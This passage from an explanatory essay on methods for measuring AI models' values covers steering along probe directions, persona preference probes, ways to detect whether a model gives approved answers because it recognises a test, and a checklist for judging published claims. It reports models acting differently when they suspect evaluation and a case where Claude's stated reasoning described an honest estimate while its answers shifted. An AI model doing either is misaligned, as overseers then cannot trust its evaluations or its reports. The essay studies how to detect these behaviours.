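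Stronger evidence comes from changing the direction and predicting which choices will change. In *Value Entanglement*, altering activity along the morality direction repaired the confusion in the ratings. The same method could test a dimension found from judgments. If *h* is the internal activity and *v* a direction of length 1, then

*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* removes the attribute, and *h* − 2(*h*·*v*)*v* reverses it.

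Suppose intent contributes *w*(*x*ᴬ − *x*ᴮ) to the log odds of calling harm A worse than harm B, and the network represents intent only along the direction *v*. Removing *v* should make that contribution zero, and reversing it should flip the contribution's sign. For two harms that differ only in intent, an 80–20 split should become 50–50 when *v* is removed and 20–80 when it is reversed. Judgments of pairs with equal intent shouldn't change. Adding *v* everywhere is less informative because it raises the apparent intent of both harms equally, leaving the difference unchanged.

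If intervening on the direction doesn't change the model's choice, the intent dimension isn't refuted, because the network may still use intent through another direction. A change shows that the direction affects the choice, but labelling it "intent" still requires the tests with edited items described earlier.

A probe can also detect a model's overall preference without revealing the reasons for it. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained probes to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B would choose, and found a direction that followed their preferences as the prompts changed. According to a summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, a probe trained on the helpful assistant could also predict and steer the choices of an evil persona with largely opposite preferences. The direction therefore seems to represent how attractive a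 task is to whichever character the model is playing. Like the utility probes in "Utility Engineering", it reveals little about which considerations make the task attractive.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognise that a question is a test, or give the answer that earned approval in training. Because such answers can be very consistent, high coherence does not rule out this problem, and the answers would pass the tests on new pairs and probably those on new items and wording.

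Close agreement between models' stated values is a warning sign if their behaviour differs. Wang and colleagues cite *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which found that stated values were almost identical across models, and much more uniform than people's, but that models' behaviour often departed from them. Similar training on what to say would produce this pattern, but so would similar values with noisier measurements of behaviour, so the reliability of each measure matters.

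Varying how test-like the setting is gives a sharper check. Suppose that people who know the developers' published rules rate how strongly a developer would approve of each option. Researchers can then fit

log odds = Σ *w*ₖ Δ*x*ₖ + *r* × (difference in approval),

once for questions that look like an ethics exam and once for the same decisions inside ordinary work. If *r* is much larger in the exam, recognition of the test is probably affecting the answers. If *r* is equally large in both, the trained answer also guides ordinary choices, and on the "as if" reading it is one of the model's values. As with any attribute, approval has to vary separately from the others.

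Asking the model whether it suspects a test is less reliable. In the giraffe task, Claude's reasoning described an honest estimate while the estimate shifted in the good cause's favour. Betley and colleagues could see the bias clearly only when they compared many answers with the threshold rule reversed. A reasoning trace that never mentions a test is similarly weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. It helps to offer choices with no obviously approved answer, as Wang and colleagues did with tasks. Stated preferences and behaviour should also be measured in separate conversations, so that the model can't match its behaviour to its earlier answer.

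### A checklist for published claims

1. Does the study identify the exact model, client, settings and wording, and did it vary the order and labels of the options?
2. How often did the model refuse or call the options equal, and does the finding survive another way of counting those replies?
3. Could the model answer control questions in the same format?
4. Do the items vary the claimed consideration separately from severity, topic, length and the approved answer?
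5. Does the scale beat a simple rule, such as "more lives are better", and how close does it come to the model's own consistency?
6. Did the researchers predict answers about new items, or only new pairs of old ones?
7. If the study names a dimension, did editing that property change the answers as the name implies?
8. If it reports an exchange rate, does it give the slope, the margin of error and the range across contexts?
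9. If it claims an effect on behaviour, did it measure the behaviour in a separate conversation? If it found no effect, did some other cue show that the behaviour could change?
10. If it cites a probe, did the researchers test for related attributes, and did changing the direction alter only the choices it should?
11. Does the wording of the claim match the hardest test it passed? "Chooses X over Y when asked" needs only reliable answers, while "acts to bring about X" needs evidence from actions.
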